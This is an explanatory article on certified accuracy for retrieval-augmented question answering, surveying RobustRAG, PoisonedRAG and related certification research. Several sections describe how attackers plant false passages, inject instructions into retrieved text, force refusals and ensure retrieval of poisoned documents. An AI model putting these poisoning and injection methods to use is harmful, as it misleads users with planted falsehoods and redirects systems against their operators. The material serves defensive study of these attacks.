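# Certified Accuracy for Question Answering under Bounded Attacks

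## Question answering from retrieved passages, and how it is attacked

Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that a question-answering system answers correctly and for which a proof shows that no attack within a stated limit can make the answer wrong. A typical limit lets the attacker write one of the ten passages that a language model reads before it answers. Ordinary accuracy measures only how often the system answers correctly when there is no attack.

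In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a defended system called RobustRAG and tested it on 100 questions about recent news, using the small open model Llama-2-7B-Chat. With no attacker present, the system answered 64 questions correctly. For 34 of those, the researchers could prove that one malicious passage among the ten retrieved, whatever its wording, would not make the answer wrong. They had no such proof for the other 30, which might or might not stay correct under attack.

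### One question, from retrieval to score

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. That knowledge goes out of date and has gaps, which the model often fills with fluent but false answers. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. When a question comes in, the system looks up relevant text and gives it to the model. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard parts: a knowledge database (which may hold encyclopedia entries, news reports or financial records), a retriever that searches it, and the language model.

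Given the question "What is the highest mountain?", the retriever converts it into a vector, a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and compares that vector with the vector for every text in the database. It then returns the k most similar texts. In a product that searches the web, a search engine does this job. Xiang and colleagues used Google Search and set k to 10. One of the ten texts might be an encyclopedia sentence naming Mount Everest, another a list of Himalayan peaks, and a third an irrelevant advertisement for climbing boots.

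Next the system joins everything into a single prompt. Write i for the operator's instruction, which can be as short as "answer the query using the retrieved passages", q for the question, p₁ to pₖ for the passages, and ⊕ for placing texts end to end. The response r is then

$$r = \mathrm{LLM}(i \oplus q \oplus p_1 \oplus \dots \oplus p_k).$$

Most of the problems described below arise because this formula, though very simple, joins the operator's instruction, the user's question and web pages written by strangers into one continuous text for the model.

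A deployed system only has to produce a response, but a test also needs a scorer to decide whether the response is correct. In the question-answering tests of Xiang and colleagues, the scorer gives 1 if the reference answer appears in the response and 0 otherwise. If the only reference answer is "Mount Everest", the response "The highest mountain is Mount Everest" scores 1, but "Sagarmatha", the mountain's Nepali name, scores 0 even though it is correct. The system's clean accuracy is its average score over all the test questions when nobody is attacking it.

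Retrieval raises that number considerably. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 2% of the news questions correctly without any passages, and 61% with ten passages and no defense. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the figures were 10% and 57%. Most of the correct answers therefore depended on the passages, which gives whoever writes the passages a lot of influence over the answers.

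### A passage that asserts a falsehood

Xiang and colleagues call an attack retrieval corruption when the adversary controls some of the passages that the retriever returns. In the earlier example, one of the ten passages about mountains could be changed to state, in the tone of an encyclopedia, that the highest mountain on Earth is Mount Fuji. The model may then answer "Mount Fuji", even though the user's question and the model's weights are the same and nobody broke into a server.

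The best-known attack of this type is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a question and a false answer in advance, such as "Tim Cook" for who runs OpenAI, and plants a few texts that lead the model to give that answer. The attacker cannot read the database or query the language model, and in the harder of the two versions also knows nothing about the retriever. They can only get text into the sources from which the operator collects the database. They can edit articles if the source is Wikipedia, or put up a site or post fake news if it is the open web, but a company's private database requires an insider. For Wikipedia, Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of the documents.

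With five planted texts per question in a database of nearly 2.7 million, the harder version of the attack produced the chosen false answer to 97% of its target questions from Natural Questions. Five texts are a tiny share of the database, but the model receives only the k texts that the retriever returns, and five can be a large part of that short list. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that in their own set-up the attack succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions targets, but on only 11% after they added more texts with the correct answer to the database.

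The claim that false passages succeed only when they outnumber correct ones looks too strong as a strict rule. Xiang and colleagues planted a single false passage among the ten, and the undefended Llama system's accuracy on the news questions fell from 61% to 9%. The model could answer only 2% of these questions without passages, so it must have found most of its correct answers in them. At least one genuine passage therefore usually contained the right answer to those questions, but one false passage was still enough to change most of the model's answers. On Natural Questions, accuracy fell less, from 57% to 33%. This may be because more of the other nine passages agreed with each other, since older questions have more pages written about them than recent news does.

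These are laboratory systems with a model from 2023. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) explains that commercial AI search follows the same plan with extra stages. The product rewrites the user's question before searching, and another component ranks the results for relevance and credibility before the model writes its answer. These stages have not removed the vulnerability. In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google were repeating the claim, as he recounted in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Both later stopped, according to Gizmodo, but fixing one claim does not prevent the same method from working with another.

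Larger studies found similar results. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) set up 56 topics on which the web held little or no reliable material, published one page on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Their pages surfaced in 31% of responses. Only 26.8% of the planted content that responses cited or used came with a warning. Liu and colleagues invented a concept that had never appeared online and posted about it from ordinary accounts on public platforms. Eight of the ten AI-search products they tested cited the posts within seven days.

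Both teams counted how often their content appeared, which is a looser measure than counting wrong answers. In all of these cases, the planted page had almost no competition. Germain remarks that AI tools do well on common knowledge, such as Plato's main ideas, because many sources give the same information. The highest mountain is also common knowledge, so it is a poor target, although it makes a convenient example. The realistic targets are questions that few sources cover, such as those about a new product, a local business, or an event from the same morning.

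### A passage that carries an instruction

A planted passage can also order the model to answer "Mount Fuji" without arguing for it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack and called it indirect prompt injection. It is indirect because the attacker never talks to the system. They leave the text somewhere, and an innocent user's question later causes the system to retrieve it.

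The attack exploits the joined-up prompt described above. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the retrieved passages as ordinary language in the same prompt, with no hard boundary between them, so it may follow a planted instruction that a human reader would dismiss. Greshake and colleagues say that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. They demonstrated the problem on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications they had built themselves, and most of the harms that worried them go well beyond wrong answers. An injected instruction can try to extract the user's private data, or make a system with access to email pass the instruction on to other people. Certified accuracy for question answering doesn't protect against those harms, because it concerns only the answer.

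Injected instructions reduced answer accuracy more than false passages did. When Xiang and colleagues put one injected instruction among the ten passages, the undefended Llama system's accuracy on the news questions fell to 1%, compared with 9% for one false passage. However, Zou and colleagues argue that a passage full of commands is easier to detect, whereas a false statement about a mountain looks much like a true one, and a filter that could reliably tell them apart would make the language model largely unnecessary.

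An attacker may also want the system to give no answer. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes attacks meant to make the system reply that it does not know, either to chosen questions or whenever a particular word appears. A scorer that looks for "Mount Everest" gives such a reply 0, just as it does "Mount Fuji". A proof that an answer stays correct does not need to account for the attacker's motives or methods, because a falsehood, an instruction and an induced refusal all count as the same failure.

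### Why passing known attacks was not enough

Zhang and colleagues tested 7 defenses by running 13 published attacks against them. Defenses that try to detect planted texts had a negligible effect on most attacks, and even the best performers, which combined detection with other measures, gave only partial protection. Good results would have been much harder to interpret than these, because attackers can read the paper that describes a defense and design new attacks to get past it.

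Some defenses for image classifiers looked strong against existing attacks but failed against attacks designed to defeat them. These defenses were meant to counter adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but which the classifier gets wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting such pictures. Two of them caught nearly 100% of the pictures that earlier attacks produced, but failed completely against attacks that Carlini and Wagner designed with the detector in mind. The other eight did little better against such attacks. A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single leading conference and broke six fully and one partially. The usual attacks search for damaging changes by following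 the classifier's gradient, which indicates which small changes to the picture do the most harm. All seven broken defenses made the gradient less useful without removing the damaging changes, so they looked strong only because the usual attacks failed to find those changes.

Defenses for language models have since failed in the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

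Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack shows that a defense fails, while the defender has to show that no attack can work, which no number of failed attacks can prove. They left two defenses out of their study because they came with proofs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the turn to proofs as a response to the string of broken defenses and an attempt to escape a "cat-and-mouse game". They write that the most anyone can say about a defense without a proof is that a specific attack failed to break it. A certified defense guarantees that the classifier's output stays the same for every input in some set around the original, such as every picture that differs from it by less than a fixed amount.

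When that idea is applied to retrieved passages, the set contains every text that anyone could put in the attacker's passages. There are infinitely many such texts, so nobody can try them all. A proof is possible only if the system's design limits how much any one passage can affect the answer, which the undefended pipeline, with its single joined prompt, does not do. Where the design does set such a limit, someone can go through the test questions one at a time and prove how many answers would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote in the passages under their control, which no collection of attacks could establish.

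## What certified accuracy counts

Certified accuracy comes from research on image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. Cohen and colleagues define it, for a given radius r, as the fraction of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no change smaller than r can alter the label. They measure the size of a change by squaring the change in each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. On their scale, a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by its full range of 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

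Write x₁ to xₘ for the test pictures, c₁ to cₘ for their correct labels, g for the classifier and δ for the attacker's change, whose size is ‖δ‖₂. Each picture then gets a value z:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x_i + \delta) = c_i \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert \delta \rVert_2 < r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Certified accuracy at radius r is the average of the z values. Nobody can try every δ, so in practice researchers count a picture only when they have proved that its z is 1.

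In 2019 Cohen and colleagues tested their method on 500 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of their classifiers had a standard accuracy of 67% and a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. This means that for 49% of the pictures, no change smaller than 0.5 could cause a wrong label. The classifier labelled another 18% correctly but without a proof that extended to radius 0.5, and it mislabelled the remaining 33% even without an attack. Later papers also report both kinds of accuracy.

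The same quantity has several names. Mangal, Leino and colleagues call it verified robust accuracy in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), and Xiang and colleagues call it certifiable robust accuracy. *PatchCleanser* (2021) reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 97.5% against attackers who may cover 1% of a picture with a square of their own design, which means that for 97.5% of the test pictures, no such square can produce a wrong label, wherever the attacker puts it. The definition has hardly changed since, and *MRCert* (2026) counts the pictures that a classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate.

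### The version for question answering

In retrieval-augmented question answering the attacker changes passages instead of pixels, and the system replies in free text. Xiang and colleagues deal with both differences through a quantity they call τ (the Greek letter tau). For one question, τ is the lowest score to which any attack within the limit can push the system's response:

$$\tau = \min_{r' \in \mathcal{R}'} M(r', a), \qquad \mathcal{R}' = \{\, \mathrm{LLM}_{\mathrm{def}}(i \oplus q \oplus \mathcal{P}'_k) \;:\; \mathcal{P}'_k \in \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{P}_k, k') \,\}$$

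The formula is easiest to read from the right. 𝒫ₖ is the list of k passages that the retriever returns without an attack, and k' is the number of passages the attacker may control. The threat ball, 𝒜(𝒫ₖ, k'), is the set of all lists the attacker could turn 𝒫ₖ into, and 𝒫'ₖ is any list in that set. The defended system, LLM_def, takes 𝒫'ₖ, the operator's instruction i and the question q, and returns a response r'. ℛ' is the set of all responses the attacker can cause this way. The scorer M scores each response against the reference answer a, and "min" takes the lowest score.

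A system has τ-robustness on a question if no reachable response scores below τ. Scores are never negative, so every system has 0-robustness on every question, and what matters is the largest τ that someone can prove. With a scorer that gives only 0 or 1, the largest τ that holds is 1 if every reachable response is correct and 0 if any is wrong. If an attacker could cause a thousand different responses to a question about the highest mountain, and 999 of them named Everest, τ would still be 0, because the attacker can choose the passages that produce the other one.

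Certified accuracy for a test of n questions is then

$$\mathrm{CA}(k') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \hat{\tau}_j(k')$$

where τ̂ⱼ(k') is the value of τ that the researchers could prove for question j when the attacker controls k' passages. The hat marks the difference between the proved value and the true one. A proof method can fail on an answer that nobody could actually break, in which case τ̂ is 0 although τ is 1, but a valid proof never puts τ̂ above τ. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy that the system would have on these questions under the worst possible attack. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a figure of 80%, which guarantees correct answers to 80% of the questions however an attacker corrupts up to k' passages for each one.

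The guarantee is stronger than it may look, because "for each one" means the attacker can use a different set of up to k' passages against every question. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) makes the same assumption about attacks on a classifier's training data, letting the attacker use the whole budget separately against each test picture. A real attacker who can plant only a few pages in total would usually do less damage.

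The average is a share of questions only because each question is scored 0 or 1. Xiang and colleagues also had their system write short biographies, which another language model rated from 0 to 100. The best certified result for the biographies, with the small open model Mistral-7B, was 51.2. That figure is an average of guaranteed minimum ratings, not the percentage of biographies that were safe.

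The definition suits question answering better than image classification in one respect. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that researchers judge an altered image by the original's label, because they often do not know the right label for the altered one. If an attacker adds enough strokes to a handwritten 3, it becomes an 8, and a classifier that labels it 8 is correct but is counted as wrong. An attacker who rewrites passages does not change the question, so the reference answer, such as Everest for the highest mountain, is still valid.

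### Four kinds of question

In a hypothetical test of ten questions, the attacker may control one passage. The system answers seven questions correctly when nobody attacks, and for five of those, a proof shows that every answer the attacker could cause is correct. One of the three wrong answers provably stays the same whatever the attacker writes.

| Answer without an attack | Proof that one malicious passage makes no difference | No such proof |
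|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong | 1 | 2 |

Only the five questions in the top left cell count, so the certified accuracy is 50%.

The two correct answers without a proof may be breakable, or the proof method may have failed on them. Mangal and colleagues stress that, for most practical methods, a missing certificate does not imply that a successful attack exists. Xiang and colleagues' method has to go through the combinations of words that an attacker could add to the system's final prompt. To save computation, it stops and records a τ of 0 when more than 15 words are in dispute, so the question counts the same as one that an attacker has already broken.

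A wrong answer can be very hard to change. If nine of the ten genuine passages repeat the same common mistake, one malicious passage will not outweigh them. For multiple-choice questions, Xiang and colleagues let the passages vote, and a large enough majority proves that the winning option stays the winner. They then compare that option with the reference answer and set τ to 0 if it is wrong.

If certified accuracy didn't check answers for correctness, a useless system could get a perfect result. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, consider a classifier that gives every picture the same label, so no attack of any size can change its output. The equivalent for question answering would be a program that replies "Mount Everest" to every question. All of its answers are provably unchangeable, but its certified accuracy is only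 the share of test questions whose correct answer is Mount Everest.

The system answers the last two questions incorrectly. An attacker might be able to change those answers, possibly to correct ones, but both questions still have a τ of 0. The attacker can plant exact copies of the displaced passages, so the threat ball includes the case where the system gives its original wrong answer. For the same reason, certified accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy.

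Some papers also report accuracy among only the provably fixed outcomes, which can be much higher. In the example, six of the ten outcomes are provably fixed and five of those six are correct, so this figure is 83%. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) calls this conditional certified accuracy, and calls the share of all test items absolute certified accuracy. In its tests, where a model predicted an angle and was allowed an error of up to 10 degrees, three methods had absolute certified accuracies of 95%, 39% and 2% at the same radius, but their conditional figures were all near 100%. Conditional certified accuracy helps a user judge how far to trust a certificate, but it doesn't measure how often a method produces one.

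### An answer may change and stay correct

Mangal and colleagues call a classifier locally robust at a picture if every allowed change leaves its label the same, whether or not that label is correct. Sun and colleagues use "robustly correct" for the stronger property that every reachable label is the true one. For a classifier, testing for robust correctness directly is equivalent to testing for both local robustness and a correct original label, because a label that starts out correct and never changes is always correct. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) takes the second approach, multiplying a 0-or-1 value for a correct prediction by a 0-or-1 value for a certified one and averaging the products.

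This equivalence does not hold for free text. Suppose the reference answer is "Everest" and the system replies "Everest". With one malicious passage in the list, the reply might become "Mount Everest" or "Everest is the highest". Each of these contains the reference answer and scores 1, so the attack has changed the wording but not the score. If these are the only reachable responses, τ is 1 and the question counts. A rule that required identical wording would exclude the question even though every reachable response is correct, and would probably leave very few certified answers in any test of free-text responses. Under the looser rule, however, the guarantee depends on the scorer, since a response that the scorer wrongly accepts counts as correct.

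The two properties coincide again when the system must choose from a list of options. On a multiple-choice version of the news questions, Xiang and colleagues' system with Llama-2-7B-Chat had a clean accuracy of 78% and a certified accuracy of 69%, so nearly nine in ten of its correct answers had a certificate. When the same model had to write short answers, only 34 of its 64 correct answers had one. Much of the difference is probably because an attacker can make the system give only a few different answers to a multiple-choice question, though such questions are easier in other ways too.

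Checking correctness also requires a reference answer, which is available in a test but not in ordinary use. Mangal and colleagues describe classifiers that check each input as it arrives and refuse to answer when they cannot certify it. An input that passes gets the same label the unaltered picture would have had, but that label could still be wrong. Xiang and colleagues' procedure needs both the reference answer and a set of uncorrupted passages, so researchers can run it only on a benchmark, and the answers people get in ordinary use have no certificate.

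### Refusals

A final reply of "I don't know" scores 0, so a single reachable refusal makes τ 0 and the question does not count. RobustRAG lets the model say "I don't know" about individual passages, most of which may be irrelevant, but only the final response is scored.

In research on classifiers, the certification procedure itself can also abstain. Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstains when no label leads clearly enough in its samples, and they count those pictures as failures. *Robust Privacy* (2026) explains why such cases should be reported openly: a failed certification has no radius to report, and leaving the failures out would overstate the guarantee. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also counts both abstentions and wrong predictions against the system.

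Other researchers do not count refusals under attack as errors. *Playing it Safe* (2019) argues that in many applications a classifier may reasonably decline to label a tampered picture, so it counts an attack as successful only if the classifier gives a wrong label. A system that always refuses then has an error rate of 0% under attack, so the paper also reports the error rate on ordinary pictures, where refusals count as errors and the same system scores 100%. A guarantee against wrong labels under attack may be what a hospital wants from a diagnostic tool, but it is weaker than certified accuracy, and the two numbers are not comparable.

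Even a certificate in the style of Cohen and colleagues does not rule out refusals. Their proof concerns an ideal classifier that returns the most common label over all possible random noise, which no computer can calculate exactly. The program used in practice takes a sample and abstains when the result is close. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can make the result close with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, and so force the program to abstain often. The definition for question answering accounts for these refusals, because ℛ' contains the responses that the system would actually give, including refusals.

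### Certified radius and the curve

The ten-question example has so far used only one budget, k' = 1. A question's certified radius is the largest budget for which it has a certificate. Suppose the seven correct answers have certified radii of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. A radius of 0 means that the answer is correct without an attack but isn't proven to withstand even one malicious passage. The three wrong answers have no certified radius, even though one of them provably stays the same for budgets up to k' = 4.

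Certified accuracy at k' is the share of all ten questions whose certified radius is at least k'. The right-hand column of the table shows what this share would be if it also included wrong answers that provably cannot change.

| Passages the attacker controls (k') | Questions with a certificate | Certified accuracy | If unchangeable wrong answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 70% | 100% |
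| 1 | 5 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 3 | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 10% |

With no attacker, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy. The right-hand column starts at 100% because no answers change without an attack, and it would start there even if the system got every question wrong. At k' = 4, the only remaining guarantee is that one wrong answer will stay wrong.

Certified accuracy can only fall or stay level as the budget grows, since a proof against two malicious passages also covers one. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers had certified accuracies of 57%, 46%, 37% and 29% at radii 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, but 0% at 2.0. The sudden drop came from the proof method, which cannot certify beyond a certain distance with a limited number of samples, so the classifier might have withstood larger changes. Xiang and colleagues' curve for ten passages also reaches zero,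 at k' = 5, but for a more basic reason. Once half of the passages are malicious, the useful genuine ones can no longer outnumber them, and even a careful human reader could not tell from the passages alone which side was right.

Levine and Feizi's curves are the closest precedent for the ones in question answering, because their budget is also a whole number, the number of training pictures the attacker may insert or delete. They summarize each curve by the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%. In the ten-question example, that budget is one passage. For handwritten digits, one version of their defense had a clean accuracy of 95.85% and reached 50% certified accuracy at 448 insertions or deletions, while another had a clean accuracy of 93.36% and reached it at 509, so neither was better on both measures. On a harder set of small photographs, a version with a clean accuracy of 44.52%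 had no such budget, because its curve started below 50%.

Another common summary is the average certified radius, which gives wrong answers a radius of 0. In the example, the average is 0.9. A second system that got only three of the ten questions right, each with a certified radius of 3, would also average 0.9. Its certified accuracy would be 30% at every budget from 0 to 3, so it would be far worse than the first system when there is no attacker, but better against three malicious passages. An operator would care about this difference but could not see it from the average alone.

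Sun and colleagues found that this average can even favor a classifier that gives every picture the same label. On a test with two equally common labels, they compared this constant classifier with one that labelled every picture correctly in 90% of noisy trials. The constant classifier had the higher average radius, 0.565 against 0.544, when the certification procedure used 50 trials per picture. It fell slightly behind with 100 trials and was ahead again with 200. It mislabelled half of the pictures throughout, which would have been visible at the first point of the curve, where it scores 50%.

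## What the attacker is allowed to do

A proof that an answer stays correct covers only the inputs in the threat ball, the set of inputs the attacker is allowed to produce, which researchers choose before they prove anything. A certified accuracy percentage therefore can't be interpreted without knowing its ball, and percentages for different balls don't show which defense is better. Two balls matter most for systems that read text. One lets the attacker change every word a little, and the other lets the attacker write a few whole passages but not change the rest.

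### Swapping words for synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, gave each word in a text a short list of permitted substitutes. A list holds up to eight words whose vectors lie closest to the original word's, and a language model removes substitutes that would make the text read like nonsense. Write x₁ to x_L for the words of the text and S(x, i) for the list at position i, which also includes the original word. The threat ball is then

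$$B(x) = \{\, \tilde{x} \;:\; \tilde{x}_i \in S(x, i) \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

The number of versions an attacker can choose from is the product of the lengths of all the lists. A review with 33 changeable words and eight substitutes for each has 9³³ versions, or about 3 × 10³¹, and Jia and colleagues found a median of 10³¹ for real film reviews. Even one swap can change a classifier's answer. An ordinary classifier correctly labelled a review as negative when its writer had "finally found" a worse movie, but as positive when the writer had "finally discovered" one.

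Jia and colleagues certified two classification tasks, but not question answering. When labelling IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, their best network had a certified accuracy of 74.2%. A search for damaging substitutions lowered its accuracy to 75.0%, so its accuracy under the worst possible substitutions must lie between those two figures. Training for this guarantee reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 89%, but its certified accuracy was 0.1%.

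The other task, SNLI, gives the system two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The best certified accuracy was 72.7%. The task is a little like answering a question from a passage, with the premise as the evidence. However, the attacker could change only the hypothesis, whereas in retrieval corruption the attacker changes the evidence.

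*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) also certified classifiers, but its lists included any word whose vector was similar enough to the original word's. It reported a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB with the language model BERT. On Amazon reviews, the best result in its comparison was only 24.92%.

With the same synonym lists and the same type of network, Ye and colleagues' method scored 81.16% on IMDB and Jia and colleagues' older method scored 79.74%, a difference of 1.4 points. The rest of the 13-point gap between the newer method's 87.35% and the older method's original 74.2% came from a different set of allowed substitutions and a stronger language model. The older method rose from 74.2% to 79.74% when Ye and colleagues ran it with their own synonym lists. The change of lists probably explains much of that rise, although they also retrained the network.

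A synonym ball can also limit how many words the attacker changes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, measure a classifier's safe radius by the number of changed words. When the radius is small, a computer can test every case. A 200-word text with eight substitutes per word has 1,600 versions that differ in one word and about 1.3 million that differ in two. Even a few changes can be enough to fool a classifier. Yang and colleagues' attacks on BERT succeeded on more than 89% of IMDB reviews and changed 4.5 words on average.

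None of these balls includes the attack that matters most for question answering. An attacker limited to synonyms cannot change "Mount Everest" to "Mount Fuji", and about half of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary have no permitted substitute. The synonym lists have to be narrow because the correct label must stay correct after the swaps. When Jia and colleagues tried linking each word to its neighbors, their neighbors, and so on, 19,122 words ended up in one group that included both "excellent" and "terrible".

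### Writing whole passages

Xiang and colleagues limit only the number of passages the attacker controls, k'. The attacker may write anything in those passages and place them anywhere in the ranking. The attacker also knows the defense, the model's weights, the knowledge base and the user's question.

This ball and the synonym ball each contain attacks that the other does not. If the attacker may rewrite any one passage, a certificate covers every falsehood and injected instruction that could appear in it, but not a single synonym swapped in each of two passages. A certificate against synonyms would cover synonym swaps in all ten passages, but no planted falsehood. Neither certificate covers changes to the user's question unless the researchers let the attacker alter it too.

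Malicious passages can get into the list in two ways. Let p₁ to pₖ be the original passages, with the best match first.

- **Injection:** the attacker adds k' new passages at any positions. The genuine passages keep their wording and their order, but the list has room for only k, so the last k' genuine passages drop out. The survivors are always p₁ to pₖ₋ₖ′.
- **Modification:** the attacker chooses any k' of the original passages and replaces them with malicious ones, which may again go anywhere in the list. Any k − k' of the originals may survive.

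With ten passages and k' = 1, injection always removes p₁₀, while modification can remove any of the ten. A proof against modification therefore has ten sets of survivors to deal with at k' = 1, and 45 at k' = 2. One of those sets is the one that injection leaves behind, so a modification attacker can produce every list that an injection attacker can:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{inj}}(\mathcal{P}_k, k') \subseteq \mathcal{A}_{\text{mod}}(\mathcal{P}_k, k')$$

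The lowest score over a larger set of possible attacks cannot be higher, so modification is at least as strong an attack on every question. Xiang and colleagues measured the gap with Mistral-7B on the recent-news questions from RealtimeQA and on Natural Questions. They tested two versions of RobustRAG. One builds its answer from keywords that recur when the model reads each passage separately, and the other adds up the model's next-word probabilities across the passages. On multiple-choice questions, the model answers from each passage separately, and RobustRAG picks the most common answer.

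| Questions, with k = 10 and k' = 1 | Version | Certified accuracy, injection | Certified accuracy, modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | Keywords | 38% | 28% |
| RealtimeQA | Next-word probabilities | 37% | 23% |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 26% | 20% |
| Natural Questions | Next-word probabilities | 29% | 13% |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Voting | 71% | 59% |

Both columns cover the same system and questions. With keywords, ten of the 38 certified news questions lost their certificate only because the attacker could choose which genuine passage to remove. Low-ranked passages are usually less relevant, so injection tends to push out the least useful one. A modification attacker can replace the most useful passage, which removes support for the true answer as well as adding support for a false one.

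The choice of ball even affected which version of RobustRAG scored higher. On Natural Questions, the next-word version was three points ahead under injection but seven points behind under modification. Each point is one question here, so the three-point lead means little, but a reader who saw only the injection results would not expect the next-word version to fall behind under modification.

Xiang and colleagues' main results, including the 34 certified answers with Llama-2, are for injection attacks. They apply to an attacker who publishes a new page and gets it into the search results. Someone who edits a Wikipedia article or breaks into a site that already ranks well is carrying out a modification attack, so the lower figures for modification apply.

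### When the passages cannot settle the answer

For some questions, no defense that relies only on the retrieved passages can work. Xiang and colleagues divide these passages into useful genuine, irrelevant genuine and malicious ones, and argue that the task makes sense only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones.

Suppose two passages name Everest as the highest mountain, two name Fuji, and six are irrelevant. The attacker may have written the Fuji passages, in which case the true answer is Everest, or the Everest passages, in which case it is Fuji. A system that relies only on these ten passages must give the same response in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one. The attacker has an even greater advantage if most of the relevant passages are malicious.

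The total number of passages does not matter here, because irrelevant ones support neither answer. If only one of ten passages is useful, an attack with k' = 1 is already too strong, and retrieving twenty will not help unless some of the extra ones are useful. Modification raises the requirement because it can replace a useful passage with a malicious one. To keep a useful majority at k' = 1, a question needs two useful passages left after an injection, but three before a modification. The number of sources that cover each question therefore limits certified accuracy, and a low figure may partly reflect a shortage of sources.

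Having a majority of useful texts makes a correct answer possible but does not guarantee it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* introduces an attack in which the attacker plants only one text per question, worded to counteract the texts that support the correct answer.

A model could get around the limit by answering from memory, but Xiang and colleagues set this option aside because a system with reliable memory would not need retrieval. They also exclude rankings and dates as evidence, since attackers can manipulate both. Memory can still matter, since Mistral-7B answered 30% of the Natural Questions correctly without any passages. A program that ignored the passages and always gave those answers would have a certified accuracy of 30% at every k', slightly above both versions of RobustRAG at k' = 1. With no attacker, it would do much worse than the keyword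 version, which gets 61% right. On recent news, Mistral answers only 8% of questions correctly from memory.

### Documents planted and passages retrieved

The budget k' counts malicious passages among the k that the model reads. Attackers are usually limited instead by how many documents they can plant in the database or on the web. *Divide and Doubt* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks, sets the number of passages retrieved independently of the number the attacker may insert for each question. If an attacker plants five documents, the retriever may return anywhere from none to all five. A certificate for k' = 1 covers the attack only if the retriever returns at most one of them.

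Attackers can make it very likely that their planted texts are retrieved. In the harder version of PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, Zou and colleagues put the target question at the start of each planted text, because nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same method on two smaller collections of scientific and medical documents, SciFact and NFCorpus, with a retriever that combined word matching and vector comparison.

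| Database | Texts in it | Planted per question | Average places taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 5 | 4.8 of 5 |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 5 | 5.0 of 5 |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 5 | 4.5 of 5 |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 5 | 5.0 of 10 |
| NFCorpus | 3,633 | 5 | 4.2 of 10 |

Five documents are about 0.1% of SciFact, but they made up half of the ten retrieved passages, the share at which RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls to zero. An attacker limited to 0.1% of the database is therefore not necessarily weaker than one limited to 10% of the retrieved passages.

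Even with a limit on planted documents per question, k' can exceed that limit. When Sung and colleagues planted five documents for every question in the test at once, planted documents took an average of 6.3 of the ten places on SciFact, because some documents meant for other questions were also retrieved. Retrieval systems also often split long documents into chunks before indexing them, so one planted document could supply several passages.

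These attackers knew the user's exact question. Sung and colleagues call their conditions stress assumptions, not estimates of how often such attacks happen. They also tested attackers with partial knowledge on 162 longer SciFact questions. When the attacker had only two randomly chosen words from each question, at least one of the five planted documents reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, this rose to 89.5%.

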